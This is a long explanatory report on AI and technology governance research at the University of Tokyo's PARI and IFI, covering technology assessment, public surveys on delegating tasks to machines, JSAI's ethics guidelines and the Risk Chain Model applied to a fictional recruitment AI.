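# The University of Tokyo's Policy Alternatives Research Institute and AI governance research in Japan

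## The institute and its approach to governing new technology

The Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI) was a policy think tank at the University of Tokyo that opened in July 2008. In April 2019, the university merged it with a sustainability research centre to form the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI). Two PARI researchers became prominent in the Japanese debate on governing artificial intelligence (AI): Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor of public administration who directed PARI in its early years, and Arisa Ema, who studies AI's benefits and risks for society and joined in 2018. Shiroyama's group worked on nanotechnology, vaccines and energy before AI, and its approach to AI grew out of that work.

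### A think tank under the president's office

Professors at the University of Tokyo had long advised the Japanese government as individuals, often on advisory councils, but by 2008 the university wanted to contribute as an institution. Akira Morita (2008) wrote in *Message from the Former Director* that the university founded PARI on 8 July of that year because offering policy alternatives to society had become one of its own jobs. The university put the institute under the president's office so that every faculty could take part, and gave it a staff of seven.

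Hiroshi Komiyama, then the university's president, argued in the founding leaflet of the Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI) that Japan would face problems such as ageing and rural depopulation before other countries, and that existing knowledge would not solve them. Under the leaflet's rules, PARI recruited "research units" from projects already running in the university's faculties. It could also start its own unit where researchers foresaw a problem that the public had not yet recognised. A unit normally published under its own name or its leader's, and a steering committee approved the proposals. As a rule, the unit had to present several options, with each one's merits, drawbacks and supporting data.

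PARI's range was much wider than science policy, though Shiroyama's later prominence can make it look like a science policy institute. Its anniversary press release, *一周年記念フォーラム開催について* (October 2009), listed nine units, covering security in Northeast Asia, intellectual property, technology governance, medical information technology, regenerative medicine, bioethics, aviation, medical devices, and legal guardianship for older people whose judgement is failing. Shiroyama headed the technology governance unit, whose brief was to find policies that avoid a technology's social risks and make the most of its benefits. By April 2012, according to PARI's *Message from the Director* (2012), the institute had 14 units, 92 researchers and 11 published proposals, though these figures don't show whether a ministry took up any of the proposals.

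Morita was the first director. Shiroyama had succeeded him by 10 August 2010, when he signed PARI's *Message from the Director 2010*, and was still director in April 2012. Ichiro Sakata, an engineering professor who had worked at the industry ministry, was director by June 2016, when he signed a message that already listed AI among the institute's fields. Kiichi Fujiwara, a scholar of international politics, was director by September 2017, when he signed that month's message. PARI's *People* page (2019), from a month before the merger, lists Fujiwara as director and Shiroyama as vice director and a member of nine research units, including technology governance and the "Next Generation Sky System" unit on aviation.

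On 1 April 2019 PARI merged with the Integrated Research System for Sustainability Science (IR3S) to form the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI), with Fujiwara as director. The university announced the merger in *東京大学未来ビジョン研究センター (Institute for Future Initiatives) の設立について* (2019). IFI kept PARI's task of offering research-based alternatives and, according to its English account of its founding, added much longer-term visions of society, measured in centuries. Kensuke Fukushi, who came from IR3S, was director by July 2025, when he took part in a signing ceremony with RIKEN, Japan's national research institute.

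The Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) bases its AI work in the Technology Governance Policy Research Unit, which it inherited from the Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI). *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (Institute for Future Initiatives, 2023) lists an AI Governance Project within that unit on its title page, and the University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project* page gives an IFI office as the contact. Shiroyama was still presenting the unit's AI research in March 2024 (Institute for Future Initiatives, 2024).

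### Steering a technology before its effects are known

Technology governance is how governments, firms, experts and the public together steer the development and use of a technology. In *新興技術ガバナンスの構造*, a working paper on emerging technologies, Shiroyama (2023) argues that governance is needed because a technology has many possible uses and brings risks along with its benefits. Much of the thinking behind this comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

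Shiroyama takes up a dilemma about timing that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology's course while it is young, but they cannot yet know its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, control comes too late to make much difference. Shiroyama proposes detecting problems as early as possible and setting up a process through which each discovery changes how people use the technology.

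That answer gives Shiroyama a reason to favour soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and codes meant to guide conduct without legal penalties. Officials can write soft law quickly and revise it easily, and it leaves room for innovation. He also acknowledges its weaknesses: nobody can be forced to comply, the drafting process may lack legitimacy and transparency, and firms cannot be sure the rules will not change. He expects governments to combine soft law with binding law.

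All this relies on knowledge from technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely benefits, harms and social effects early enough to inform decisions. Shiroyama's fullest account of it is *先進技術の社会影響評価（テクノロジーアセスメント）手法の開発と社会への定着*, the final report of a project that ran from 2007 to 2011. Tatsujiro Suzuki led the project until January 2010, when he joined Japan's Atomic Energy Commission and Shiroyama took over. The group asked assessors to be independent and impartial, to look for a broad range of effects, and to report to citizens, politicians and officials.

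The group found two older models of technology assessment abroad, one run by experts and one built on citizen participation. It proposed a "third generation" that would draw on both, a network of small units in universities, research agencies and non-profit groups. It chose the name partly for promotion, and admitted that it wanted a fresh concept because some people in Japan still thought of technology assessment as something old that had failed.

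In his slides on networked AI, *テクノロジーアセスメント及びリスクアセスメントの枠組みと体制*, Shiroyama gives the assessment an upstream task, identifying questions that policy ought to address, and a downstream task, helping to design rules and institutions. He wants assessors to keep an "appropriate distance" from government, close enough for their findings to reach policy but free enough to cross the boundaries between ministries.

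The slides also separate measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Risk assessment multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, and even this calculation involves hidden choices, such as whether to count only deaths or injuries too. Risk management involves deciding which risks are tolerable. To decide, officials need to know a technology's benefits and who receives them, since a society may reject a technology with large total benefits if a few people receive most of them. Shiroyama identifies the effect of AI and robots on jobs as a question of this kind.

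He gives the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of experts failing to inform one another. In February 2002 a civil engineering society published a method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants, which started from the largest tsunami on record and varied the parameters slightly. That August, seismologists on a government committee warned that earthquakes beyond any on record could strike along the plate boundary. Tsunami specialists came to stress how uncertain their predictions were and how little sea walls could guarantee, but this sense of uncertainty never reached the people in charge of nuclear safety.

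The 2007–2011 project tested ways of getting such groups to talk before a decision was due. Its medical team studied nanoscale drug carriers for treating cancer. The team held 19 interviews and identified nine kinds of stakeholder, including pharmaceutical companies, drug reviewers and patients. Between July 2009 and February 2010 it ran three round tables, each with six experts and stakeholders. The participants had to write the conclusions themselves and agree on the wording, and the project published a report from each meeting.

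A parallel assessment of the vaccine against human papillomavirus, the cause of cervical cancer, went worse. A student and two project members interviewed six people, including scientists, a clinician, vaccine campaigners and a group for people with vaccine side effects. They meant to lay out choices for policymakers, such as compulsory or voluntary vaccination. An expert reviewer refused to approve the draft, objecting that it contained little about the technology and listed possibilities without showing how well science supported each. After several revisions, the group gave up on publishing the report and circulated it privately. The episode suggests a risk in PARI's rule of offering several options. A list of options is useful only if someone has weighed the evidence for each, which takes specialists who are willing to put their names to the work.

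### Why Japan did not build an assessment office

Japan had tried technology assessment in the 1970s, mainly in the Science and Technology Agency and the trade and industry ministry. Shiroyama's group interviewed participants and read documents from the time, and concluded that the ministries never had a motive of their own to make assessment routine. The methods were meant to model a whole system at once, which they could not do. There was no channel for feeding findings back into policy, and officials thought assessments could influence policy only by directly affecting particular decisions, overlooking the chance to change which problems the government took up. The Diet, Japan's parliament, took some interest, but only in judging individual projects.

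The group therefore proposed five possible homes for the work:

- a support office for a committee of the Diet, on the model of the former Office of Technology Assessment in the US Congress;
- a unit with some independence under the Cabinet Office;
- a unit in the Science Council of Japan, which has the right to make recommendations to government;
- a reserved share of public research money, open to universities and non-profit groups;
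- a department inside the state research agencies.

None of these produced a dedicated assessment body before the project ended in 2011. The group still judged its results satisfactory, pointing out that the government's fourth Science and Technology Basic Plan would mention technology assessment by name. In 2010 it had also set up a small project at PARI to continue the work, because PARI worked across faculties and already had contacts with practitioners. These were modest results for three and a half years of work, and the group acknowledged some of the reasons. Nanotechnology had not been the best choice of topic for Japan at the time. Few young scientists saw a career in assessment, and a public call for student proposals drew no applicants. Funding was the largest obstacle, since assessment is routine work that rarely yields a discovery, and its funder must not have a stake in the answer.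 Japan still lacked a statutory basis for technology assessment in 2024, when Keita Nakayama's *先端科学技術政策におけるテクノロジー・アセスメントの法制度設計に関する一考察* argued for one.

### Automated driving as a test

Shiroyama's questions are useful for studying transport. In *社会課題と技術を繋ぐ仕組みと人材*, a column in a traffic safety journal, Shiroyama (2010) complained that policy lagged behind technology and that medical advisory councils held no debate across ministries. He said personal mobility devices and assistive robots would need both safety regulation and road traffic rules. Automated driving soon raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. The government coordinated it through its own bodies, so the case can be used to test how well his framework fits, but it is not evidence of PARI's influence.

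At least five authorities were involved: the Cabinet Office, the National Police Agency and the ministries for communications, industry and transport, which all reported on their efforts at the Digital Agency's *Fifth workshop on the "Mobility Roadmap"* (2023). The police are responsible for traffic rules. At another Digital Agency meeting, a police official said the agreed safety benchmark was that an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The transport ministry sets vehicle standards, but for a long time it had none for automated driving equipment, which made such equipment hard to install. The vehicle law was amended in May 2019, according to *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan* (2025), a survey by the law firm City-Yuwa.

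The industry ministry wanted Japanese carmakers to lead the world. In February 2015 senior officials from its manufacturing bureau and the transport ministry's road bureau formed a joint study group. The group's work appears in the *Progress report on efforts to support the development of autonomous driving technologies* from SIP-adus, the government's research programme on automated driving. The police began their own study that October, and SIP-adus' chart of the coordinating bodies also includes meetings on liability for accidents. In 2021 the two ministries began a project on Level 4 vehicles, which drive without human help under set conditions, with working groups on civil liability, public acceptance and skills.

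This coordination left gaps. City-Yuwa's *2025 Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the safety examinations as highly specialised and slow, a problem that the transport ministry, the police and the industry ministry tackled together only in June 2024. The Digital Agency's *Mobility Working Group (16th)*, which was preparing the roadmap for 2026, was still discussing who should pay after an accident, although liability had been on the agenda for about a decade. Early detection, the first half of Shiroyama's answer to Collingridge, worked reasonably well, but turning what was detected into settled rules was slow. The coordinating bodies also do not meet his standard of an independent assessor, because they sat inside government, several of them in programmes for promoting automated driving.

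### Training people for the work

Shiroyama's group could not find enough assessors, so it began to train some. In a 2010 course at the university's public policy school, three groups of students assessed smart electricity grids, electric cars and carbon capture, doing their own interviews and writing their own reports. The school published the best report.

In 2011 the education and science ministry launched SciREX, a larger programme that combines teaching with research on how to make science policy. Under SciREX, the University of Tokyo set up its Science, Technology and Innovation Governance programme (STIG), which began in April 2013. According to the university's *STIG Program*, it takes graduate students from both the humanities and the sciences. The university's *Developing Specialists Bridging Science and Technology, Policy, and Society* sets two aims for STIG students: to know how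 policy is made and how to build evidence for it.

Students earn a certificate with 12 credits. According to the University of Tokyo's 2021 introduction, its core is a policy exercise carried out in mixed groups. Some students also attend a three-day SciREX summer camp with students from other universities and officials from the ministry; the 2017 camp wrote scenarios for 2030. The course list in the university's 2022 introduction included a case study on AI and society. The format resembles that of the 2009 round tables, since people from different disciplines have to produce one text.

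### From biotechnology to AI

The project that most clearly links this older work to AI is *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*, which Shiroyama led from April 2018 to March 2022 with Ema as one of six co-investigators. KAKEN, the national database of research grants, records a budget of 34.06 million yen and 154 outputs, including 76 talks and 50 articles, nine of which were peer-reviewed. The team compared AI governance across countries and sectors, studied Japan's rules on genome editing, and developed the Risk Chain Model, IFI's method for tracing risks through an AI service.

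Shiroyama's 2023 working paper, which came out of this project, compares two ways to regulate technology. Governments can regulate by field of use, with separate rules for food, medicine or transport, or they can regulate a technology across all fields. The European Union chose the second approach for genetically modified organisms and proposed it again for AI, while the United States judged biotechnology products one by one under existing law. In practice, countries mix the two. Fields with high safety demands, such as automated driving, already have binding law. Shiroyama therefore sees a practical advantage in keeping the cross-cutting rules for AI non-binding, because they then conflict less often with the rules for each field. He adds that cross-cutting rules are becoming more important because AI is spreading into every field. He leaves open what determines the right mix.

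Ema came to the project with different training, a doctorate in STS from the University of Tokyo with a thesis on public attitudes to surveillance technology. She had also worked on AI before PARI employed her. NII's grant database lists her as leader of a 2015–16 project on dialogue about the norms and ethics of AI. Her own page, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, shows which institution employed her at each stage.

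| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| April 2012 – March 2015 | Assistant professor, Hakubi Center, Kyoto University |
| April 2015 – March 2018 | Assistant professor, Komaba campus, University of Tokyo |
| April 2018 – March 2019 | Assistant professor, PARI |
| April 2019 – March 2020 | Assistant professor, IFI |
| April 2020 – March 2021 | Visiting researcher, National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology; no university post listed |
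| April 2021 – October 2023 | Associate professor, IFI |
| From November 2023 | Associate professor, Tokyo College, University of Tokyo |

She was therefore on PARI's staff only for its final year. She did her earlier work on AI while at Kyoto and Komaba, and her work since November 2023 counts as IFI's only where IFI took part in it or published it. The same test applies to work from the year beginning April 2020, when IFI's Technology Governance units published proposals on medical AI and on the Risk Chain Model.

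## Dialogue, surveys and professional ethics

Developers make most of the decisions about a technology in the early period that Collingridge described, when its course can still be changed. One response is to have people from outside the field help choose which problems deserve attention before products are finalized. In Europe this approach is called responsible research and innovation. Ema applied it to AI in Japan, and did much of that work before she joined PARI.

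Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) argued in *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* that technology and moral standards change each other, so a forecast of what machines will be able to do cannot settle what people will want from them. Researchers first need to know where different groups' views diverge. They added science fiction writers to the usual list of researchers, officials, businesses and the public, because many AI researchers have said that science fiction influenced their work.

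A dispute over a journal cover had already shown why outsiders matter. In 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the field's academic society, put a drawing of a robot in the form of a woman holding a broom on the cover of its journal. Critics objected to the drawing's treatment of gender, an issue that engineers talking among themselves could easily have missed because it had nothing to do with how well a robot would work. In a 2020 interview with APF Canada, a foundation concerned with Canada's relations with Asia, Ema traced the society's ethics committee and a study group called Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR) to that dispute.

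### The AIR study group

Ema co-founded AIR in 2014, according to her Tokyo Forum speaker profile, *Ema Arisa*. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's project page, *Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility*, describes the group's aims. AIR's members thought that people with different values had formed closed circles, and that unexpected quarrels and online flame wars broke out when those circles met. They wanted to build a "scheme and interface" to help such people find the values they shared.

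Members visited fields that were introducing AI or robots, ran surveys, and used what they learned to choose discussion topics. They formed a temporary network of experts and stakeholders around each topic. They wanted the work to be bottom-up and free of bias from commercial interests or existing policy.

The project's 16 investigators came from 14 universities and research institutes and worked in informatics, economics, medicine, stem cell ethics and animation culture, among other fields. All held academic posts, so the people who decided what to study were scholars, mostly from other disciplines. Workers, firms and users took part later, through the visits and surveys.

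PARI did not lead AIR. The group began about four years before PARI hired Ema, and JST lists no investigator from PARI. PARI also did not run the group's best-known survey, which AIR carried out with RISTEX, JST's institute for research on technology and society.

AIR also wrote a technology assessment report for the National Diet Library, whose researchers support Japan's parliament. This was probably *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment*, a 2018 AIR report that *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) cites. A single report from an outside study group was much less than the permanent Diet office that Shiroyama's group had wanted, but it gave legislators an assessment that neither a ministry nor a company had written.

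Ema took the same approach in her writing for general readers. Her book *AI社会の歩き方* (roughly, "how to find your way in an AI society") came out in 2019. The next year, she told APF Canada that her recent book described how various stakeholders talk about AI in their own words.

### Which tasks people would leave to machines

AIR's survey with RISTEX is the fullest record of what this approach can find out. In *Relationships between humans and machines*, Ema (2016) criticised earlier surveys for defining AI as a machine equal to a human and then asking when it would take over. Such questions treat technology as if it developed by itself and society merely received it. She wanted to ask instead how people and machines would share a task.

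The questionnaire therefore avoided the term "artificial intelligence". It described "intelligent machines and systems" that detect a person's state or wishes and act on them in advance, with examples such as self-driving cars, automated health checks and phone apps that advise on decisions. Respondents considered eight areas of life and chose the arrangement they would accept within ten years, that is, by about 2025:

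1. only humans should do the task;
2. humans take the lead and use the machine as a tool;
3. the machine takes the lead and humans supervise it;
4. people rely on the machine almost completely;
5. don't know.

The first round of the survey ran for a week in December 2015. The team recruited specialists through a Facebook group, leaflets at symposia, and the mailing lists of academic societies and a science fiction writers' club. It also paid a survey company to recruit 500 members of the public. The team excluded 21 of the 822 specialists who answered because it could not classify them. In February 2016 the company recruited another 500 people from occupations that the first round had missed.

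| Round | Group | Respondents | Men | With a graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI researchers | 110 | 88% | 90% |
| 2015 | Humanities and social science researchers | 112 | 77% | 82% |
| 2015 | Policymakers and research funders | 79 | 86% | 82% |
| 2015 | Science fiction writers, editors and critics | 45 | 78% | 24% |
| 2015 | Other scientists and engineers | 455 | 91% | 93% |
| 2015 | Public | 500 | 50% | 6% |
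| 2016 | AI researchers in companies | 150 | 94% | 8% |
| 2016 | Legal professions | 150 | 85% | 12% |
| 2016 | Civil servants and think tank staff | 100 | 94% | 12% |
| 2016 | Media | 50 | 56% | 2% |
| 2016 | Religion | 50 | 90% | 18% |

Across the groups, people were most willing to rely on machines for driving, disaster prevention and military activities, though even for driving most did not expect to rely on them completely. They were least willing to rely on machines for creative work and for life decisions such as choosing a job or a spouse, most commonly because they felt humans ought to do these things. Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) suggested in *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention* that respondents accepted machines more readily in areas that need social agreement than in areas of personal choice.

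The public chose "only humans" more often than any other group in all eight areas. Science fiction writers were the most willing to hand tasks over to machines, even more than AI researchers. Driving divided people most. About 40% of AI researchers and science fiction writers would leave it almost entirely to the machine, compared with about 10% of the public. Policymakers and funders were closer to the AI researchers than humanities scholars were on driving, disaster prevention, military activities and elder care. Supporters and opponents of using machines often gave the same reasons, with some on each side saying that their choice, machine or human, made fewer mistakes and was more reliable.

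The answers about dialogue were less encouraging for AIR. AI researchers tended to think that experts should decide the direction of research, worried little about unpredictable risks, and were reluctant to share their expertise with other communities. Humanities and social science researchers tended to take the opposite views. Science fiction writers were pessimistic about risk and the keenest to help evaluate the technology's effects, while the public was the least interested in helping. Asked when ethical, legal and social questions should be considered, respondents favoured the stage of practical use over those of ideas and basic research. This conflicts with the premise that outsiders should be involved early. Perhaps people find it easier to form an opinion about a product than about a research plan, which would be another case of Collingridge's dilemma, this time affecting the people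 consulted.

Ema and colleagues called the study preliminary, and its samples limit how far the results generalise. Only 64 of about 4,300 people on JSAI's mailing list replied, and people who answer a survey about AI and society probably care more about the subject than those who ignore it. A single government network of science and technology experts supplied 464 of the 822 specialist replies. The science fiction group had just 45 members, so 40% of it is about 18 people.

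Nine in ten AI researchers were also men with graduate degrees, whereas half of the public sample were women and few of its members had studied beyond a first degree. Part of the gap on driving could therefore come from sex or education, which a simple comparison of groups cannot separate from profession. In the second round, only about a third of the company "AI researchers" and little more than half of the legal respondents reported any university education. Either the education data contain errors or the survey company accepted people only loosely connected to these jobs.

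"Military activities" covered both combat and rescue, and "driving" included parking as well as steering, so two people who chose the same answer may have had different tasks in mind. I trust the broad ordering, with driving near one end and life decisions near the other, more than the percentage for any one profession.

 

### How employers were using AI in 2024

By 2025, when the questionnaire's ten-year horizon ended, Ema was involved in a survey of what had happened in workplaces. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that promotes responsible AI, had been collecting interviews about AI at work since 2021. The Ema Laboratory says it was secretariat to the Japanese team from 2021 to 2024. GPAI's *Global Partnership on AI Future of Work Survey Report 2024 in Japan* (2025) names 37 students, 33 from Doshisha University and four from Toyo University, who chose the organisations,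 arranged the interviews and wrote them up. The interviews covered 34 uses of AI in 11 industries.

The team sorted the systems by what they do for people. "Digital coworkers", which support a person's thinking with information, received 18 of the 36 labels (a system could have more than one). "Servant proxies", which replace a person's mental work in serving others, received 15. Automated factories, warehouses and similar systems received only two. At the launch event, Ema warned that students may have picked the kinds of AI that appear often in the news (Tokyo College, *GPAI Future of Work*, 2025). The shares therefore cannot be used to estimate how common each type is in Japanese business.

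In the translation case, many clients could not tell machine output from skilled human work, or found the machine output good enough. Demand for highly skilled translators fell, and more of the remaining work consisted of checking the machine's grammar. Masayo Fujimoto, the sociologist who led one of the Doshisha teams, described this as a change from exercising expertise to being the AI's watchman. An insurer used AI to pass on to beginners the skill of experienced assessors in spotting fraudulent claims. In logistics, robots and AI reduced walking distances and heavy lifting, and fewer workers quit, though the firms still could not find enough staff.

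That shortage shapes the report's main conclusion about jobs. Fujimoto found that when AI saved labour, employers moved regular staff to other work because they had nobody to spare. Freelancers had no such protection, and some were already losing work. She also expected some office jobs to lose value as employees became "AI operators".

The two surveys cannot be read as before and after, because the first collected opinions and the second collected accounts of practice from different people. Together, however, they show a gap in the earlier questions. Respondents in 2015 chose how humans and machines should share a task, as though society would make that decision. In translation, clients made it by accepting a cheaper product. A consultation on acceptable uses of AI would have had little effect on that outcome unless it also dealt with pay and purchasing.

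The project was meant to observe effects on workers, but in two of the three cases that GPAI profiles in detail, the interviewees were people responsible for introducing AI. Firms could also refuse to be interviewed. Kosei Miyazaki, who helped the teams find organisations, recalled that many trials had already ended when students called in 2022, and that few firms replied in 2023, when firms were still working out what to make of ChatGPT. The report does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the accounts.

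A smaller study published by IFI, Ogawa's *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (2024), reported group interviews held in November 2022 with 12 citizens, chosen to include both hopeful and anxious people. They were uneasy about AI that replaced human judgement, such as in staff appraisals or insurance claims, and much less so about shopping recommendations or smart speakers. Ogawa thought this came from a fair understanding of the technology, because participants saw that machines are free of moods but worried more that they would be rigid. The sample is too small to represent Japan, but the participants' distinction between assisting and replacing human judgement resembles the one in the 2015 answers.

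### A code for researchers and their machines

After the cover dispute, JSAI's ethics committee began working out how members of the profession should behave. Ema served on the committee from 2015 to 2022, so she took part in its work on JSAI's Ethical Guidelines, which the society released in 2017.

The guidelines have nine articles. The first eight apply to the society's members and cover contributing to humanity, obeying the law, respecting privacy, fairness, security, integrity, social responsibility and communication with the public. The ninth requires AI itself to follow the same policies as the society's members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

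The ninth article makes most sense as an instruction to builders. A researcher may scrupulously respect privacy and still release a system that violates it, which a code limited to personal conduct would not cover. The article also suited its audience, because describing machines as possible members of society leads researchers to ask what they are trying to create. Ema told APF Canada that many Japanese AI researchers were drawn to philosophical questions about human intelligence, and that the country's comics and animation had long treated robots as part of society.

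Taken literally, however, the article requires something a machine cannot give. A professional duty falls on someone who can understand a rule, choose to break it and answer for the breach. A society can reprimand or expel a member, but neither sanction means anything to a program. There is also a practical danger that people will blame the machine for what they did themselves.

This danger proved real in November 2019, when a project associate professor at the University of Tokyo, who also ran an AI company, posted racist remarks about its hiring policy and then claimed that machine learning had produced them. That August, a recruitment company had caused a scandal by selling students' data to employers. In December, three machine learning research communities responded with a joint statement that described machine learning as only a tool to assist human decisions and committed researchers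 to improving fairness. That position is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a quasi-member of society, but it is consistent with the better reading of the ninth article, as a duty on builders.

Ema's slides for a United Nations meeting divide the subject more clearly, into three parts: the ethics of researchers, such as their responsibility for military uses of their work; "AI ethics", meaning principles and research on social effects; and "ethical AI", meaning systems that are fair, transparent and explainable. The first eight articles mostly concern researchers. The ninth covers the systems in one sentence and does not specify what fairness would require of a particular program or who should test for it.

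A short code also cannot settle some disputes. By early 2020 the Japanese public was arguing over an AI system that performed new songs in the voice of Hibari Misora, a singer who had died 30 years earlier, and over a project to create a new story in the style of the late cartoonist Osamu Tezuka. Respect for privacy and fairness offers little guidance on who may speak for the dead. The ethics committee planned a symposium with the people behind both projects, using the same method as AIR, which was to bring the parties together and find out what they disagreed about.

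At the launch of the workplace survey in March 2025, Yuko Harayama, a former co-chair of GPAI's working group on the future of work, distinguished AI agents that act on human commands from "agentic AI" that comes close to full autonomy. According to Tokyo College, she asked whether AI can have agency as humans do and argued that people must first work out how much control they can keep. JSAI's nine articles do not divide that control, or the responsibility that goes with it, among a system's developer, the firm that offers it as a service and its users.

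## The Risk Chain Model for AI services

In June 2020 Ema and Takashi Matsumoto, who worked at both the audit firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu and IFI, proposed the Risk Chain Model (RCModel), a method for working out what could go wrong with a particular product and who should prevent it. Their paper, *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (2020), is addressed to firms that provide AI services, meaning services or products that rely on an AI model's output.

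Matsumoto and Ema thought that the guidelines of the time covered the general issues but made poor checklists. The serious risks differ between services, so a team that works through every item may miss the few that matter, and the cost can cancel out the benefit of using AI. The guidelines also used the same words for different things. For example, Japan's included the ability to explain a system's output in "transparency", while Singapore's treated the two separately.

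The other difficulty was that in Japan, different companies often collect the data, build the model and run the service. Google and Facebook do all three themselves, so they can address a risk at whichever stage suits them best. If a service treats people unfairly, the cause may be the data, the algorithm or the person acting on the output, and the firm whose name is on the service may control only one of these. Matsumoto and Ema wanted to give all the parties a single diagram they could use to discuss the risks.

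### Three layers and a line

The diagram has three layers. The AI system layer covers the model, its data and the surrounding software. The service provider layer covers the provider's code of conduct, operations and communication with users. The user layer covers what direct users understand, what they do and the conditions they work in. In the 2021 version, the layers contain 38 components in total, such as data balance, auditability and user ability. Some components divide a familiar principle by who must act on it. Explainability, for instance, becomes "interpretability" for the developers, who must get the model to output its reasons, and "understandability" for the provider, who must explain those reasons in words users can follow.

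A team takes one risk scenario at a time. Each scenario is a way the service could fail to achieve its values and objectives. The team marks the components that contribute to the failure and joins them with a line, called the risk chain, in the order the problem would develop. The chain can branch, and it can start in any layer. The team then looks along the chain for risk controls, which are technical, organisational or user measures that make the scenario less likely or less harmful.

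Matsumoto and Ema took the idea of layering imperfect controls from two older fields. In computer security, "defence in depth" combines measures for people, technology and operations because any single measure may fail. Japan's financial reporting rules take a similar approach to accounting fraud. To stop staff from booking a fictitious sale, a company checks the customer's credit when the order arrives, checks that the goods exist when they ship, confirms that the customer accepted them, and later checks the unpaid balance.

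Stacking controls works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that three controls each miss one unfair decision in five. If their failures are unrelated, all three together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of unfair decisions. If the same cause makes all three fail, they miss 20%, no better than a single control. A risk chain can help a team notice such shared causes, but the method does not calculate how much risk remains.

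### The five steps of the 2021 guide

The first version had a practical flaw. Arisa Morozumi, a master's student at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, reviewed the method in *データを活用したビジネスにおけるリスクマネジメント手法の考察* (2021). She explained that results had varied greatly with the person doing the assessment, and that teams had struggled to decide which risks to deal with first. Matsumoto and Ema therefore made the purpose of the service the starting point. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0* (2021) sets out five steps:

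1. Define the values and objectives of the service, including social responsibilities as well as business aims.
2. List the risk scenarios that could get in the way, and rank them by their effect on those values and objectives.
3. Draw a risk chain for each important scenario.
4. Choose controls along each chain, weighing their cost against the size of the risk.
5. Gather the controls from all the chains and give each department, contractor and user its share of the work.

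IFI advises teams to do this during development or a trial, to have the controls in place before launch, and to review them periodically as the business and the law change.

Morozumi tried the method on data services proposed for two imaginary cities and found that the list of scenarios still depended on who wrote it. She suggested writing down as many scenarios as possible and giving priority to the components that the most lines passed through. She also admitted that nobody had checked whether a component with many lines is an important one. I doubt it, since a rare and catastrophic failure might pass through only one or two components.

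### A recruitment AI, traced from data to decision

In Matsumoto and Ema's main example, a fictional global group called Company A trains a model on past job applications and their outcomes. A recruiter loads a new application and sees "pass" or "fail", with the words that most influenced the result highlighted. The recruiter treats this as advice, makes a decision and gets the head of department to approve it. The system retrains itself daily on the latest outcomes.

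They listed seven risk scenarios. In one, a recruiter learns by trial and error which phrases the AI favours, then sells the list to recruitment agents. In another, a change of punctuation reverses the result. They put unfair predictions about people of a particular country, region, race, sex or age at the top, and illustrated this risk with Amazon's recruitment AI, which had marked women down. They sorted the causes into failures to prevent, detect and respond to the unfairness.

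| Stage | Layer | Component | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | AI system | Data balance | The training data favour some groups |
| Prevention | AI system | Generalisation | The algorithm adds a bias of its own |
| Detection | AI system | Interpretability | Nobody can tell why the AI failed an applicant |
| Detection | AI system | Traceability | Nobody can check its past judgements |
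| Detection | Service provider | Fairness | Staff hold different ideas of fair treatment |
| Detection | Service provider | Transparency | A tendency against some group stays hidden |
| Detection | Service provider | Consensus | Provider and recruiters never agree what to watch for |
| Response | User | Human autonomy | The recruiter relies too much on the AI |
| Response | User | Expectation | The recruiter does not know about the tendency |
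| Response | User | Controllability | It is unclear who may overrule the AI |
| Response | User | Proper use | The final decision is itself unfair |

The chain runs from the top of the table to the bottom, with a control for each component. For the AI system, developers balance the training data, for example between men and women. The company, as service provider, warns recruiters about any bias the developers could not remove. The recruiter, as user, checks that the decision does not discriminate before making it final.

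That last control is weaker than it looks, because a recruiter reads one application at a time and bias against a group shows up only in the totals. The recruiter therefore depends on the provider's warning, and the provider depends on someone having compared the AI's results by group. If nobody makes the comparison, the later controls fail too. The accounting example has an advantage here, because the customer who confirms a delivery supplies evidence from outside the firm. Applicants have no such role in the recruitment chain. They are not the AI's users, and the 2021 guide's chart of responsibilities lists the applicant as a "data provider" with no tasks.

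The guide keeps the example but expands the list to 16 scenarios, with unfairness as number 13. It also assigns the work to more people. Top management approves the controls and considers fairness, the legal department runs a reporting desk, and the IT department keeps the logs. This is better than leaving the matter to developers and recruiters.

### What the 70% target hides

Company A judges its AI by precision, the share of applicants the AI passes who later receive an offer, and aims for 70%. Recall usually means the share of qualified applicants that the AI passes. Matsumoto and Ema define it differently and set it aside for lack of data. Such data are scarce because firms seldom learn how good the applicants they rejected were.

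To see why this matters for fairness, suppose two groups each contain 100 qualified applicants, meaning people who would get an offer if interviewed.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants the AI passes | 100 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants among those passed | 70 | 14 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| Share of qualified applicants found | 70% | 14% |

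The AI meets its target for both groups, but a qualified person in group A is five times as likely to pass as one in group B.

Company A also blocks the daily update if the new model gets fewer than 70% of its test cases right, but this safeguard would not help either. If each group also contained 900 unqualified applicants, the AI would judge 94% of group A and about 91% of group B correctly, because it would be right about nearly all the unqualified people.

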